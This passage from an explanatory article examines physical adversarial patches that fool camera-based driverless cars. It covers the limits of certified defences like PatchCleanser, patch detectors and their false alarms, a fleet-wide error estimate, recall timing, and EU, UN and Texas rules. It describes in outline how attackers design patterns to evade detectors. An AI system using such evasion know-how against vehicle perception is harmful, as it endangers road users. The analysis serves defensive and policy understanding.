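On ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly and guaranteed a correct label for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. In an image cropped closely around a stop sign 75 centimetres wide, that patch would be about 11 centimetres across. The guarantee would not cover several stickers spread over the sign or a road patch 5 metres wide.

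The repeated runs also require a lot of computation. With masks in a six-by-six grid of positions, even a clean image needs 36 runs. For 13 cameras each taking 20 images a second, that comes to 9,360 runs a second. A car could reserve the method for a few important crops, such as signs, but it would have to find the signs first, which a hiding attack is designed to prevent.

**Patch detection** needs fewer resources. A separate network looks for areas that resemble computed patterns, and the software blanks them out or raises an alarm. Older, garishly speckled patches should be fairly easy to find. Patterns that look like road dirt or street art are harder to detect, and an attacker who knows the detector can search for patterns that evade it, much as the umbrella patterns were adapted to consistency checks.

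False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If it wrongly reports a patch in one image out of 10,000, a single camera running at 20 images a second produces a false alarm about every eight minutes, and 13 cameras produce one every 38 seconds. A car can't brake each time, so it has to wait for several alarms in a row or for confirmation from another sensor, and the delay helps the attacker. Blanking out the flagged area is less disruptive than braking, but it would sometimes remove a real sign.

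None of these methods is a good substitute for a sensor that measures something a camera doesn't. Adversarial training looks the most practical for cars, since the extra computation runs on the developer's computers. Patch detection could at least help a company find suspicious images in its recordings afterwards.

### One update against one pattern

When a fleet shares one model, an attacker can print many copies of a single working pattern and use them against any vehicle or robot in the fleet. However, the operator can send a corrected model to the entire fleet, which defeats every copy at once if the correction works.

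Timing decides who gains more. Suppose m copies of a pattern are in place, n cars with the vulnerable model pass each copy every day, and the pattern fools a fraction q of them. Over D days, until the operator fixes the model or someone removes the copies, the number of errors is

m · n · q · D.

If 50 cars a day pass one copy of an adversarial pattern and it fools 5% of them, it causes an average of 2.5 errors a day, or 375 in 150 days. If the fleet grew from 4,000 cars to 20,000, up to five times as many could pass the pattern on the same streets, but developing it would take the attacker no more work than before.

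D can be long. Texas Public Radio reports that Waymo recalled vehicles in May 2026, when floodwater washed one of its cars off a road in San Antonio, and said by October that it had fixed the problem. The case illustrates that finding and testing a reliable fix takes much longer than sending out the software, though standing water isn't an adversarial object and a simpler fault might take far less time. A new version doesn't always defeat an old pattern, either, since the road patches often worked on a different version of OpenPilot.

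While an operator works on a fix, it can respond faster by keeping its cars away from the place. Waymo withdrew its cars from all highways after California banned them from highways in the state, following reports that they had driven into construction areas. A company that owns its fleet could presumably close a single street to it within minutes. Owners of private cars and drones decide for themselves where to go, and may put off updates. Teslarati reports that Tesla was aiming to deliver the first privately owned Cybercabs in December 2026, which would put some camera-only driverless cars outside a taxi operator's daily control.

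All of this assumes that someone notices the attack. If nobody does, D depends on how long the paper lasts.

### What the law requires

The main international rule is UN Regulation 155, which the European Union has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. To get a vehicle type approved, the maker must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to that vehicle, and reduce those it finds. It must also monitor attacks after sale and report to the approval authority at least once a year. ISO/SAE 21434 matters commercially because of this regulation, which, according to Röttgermann and colleagues, leads companies throughout the supply chain to ask for evidence that parts and processes meet the standard.

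Regulation 155's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by placing a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The regulation doesn't name adversarial examples, but a pattern in front of a camera arguably manipulates a sensor's information too. A vehicle maker that has read the research would find it hard to leave such patterns out of its assessment, but could still rate them as infeasible and do little about them.

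Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples. This wording covers physical stickers as well as changes to pixels. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and "where appropriate" leaves room to dispute when the measures are required.

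The article does not apply directly to cars, however. The Act exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle approval law from most of its requirements, and instead requires the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The same exemption applies to products covered by aviation law, including many drones. A camera-only driverless car could therefore win approval in Europe without its maker having to show compliance with the one provision that mentions the attack.

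Machinery, including factory arms, was on a different list when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. AI safety components in products on that list must meet Article 15 directly if the product needs an outside assessment. The Act has since been amended, so robot makers may need to check how it now treats machinery before relying on this.

The 2026 amendments also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some in policing and employment, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Neither date is a deadline for carmakers to make their vehicles resist adversarial objects, because any such requirement depends on vehicle rules that the Commission has not yet written.

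The largest driverless taxi fleets discussed here are in the United States, which does not apply Regulation 155 and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In 2026, Texas began requiring driverless-car companies to register, prepare emergency plans with local police and take part in a public engagement portal, according to Texas Public Radio. None of these duties involves testing whether a poster can make a car stop, though an emergency plan may help officers deal with a car that has stopped in front of one.
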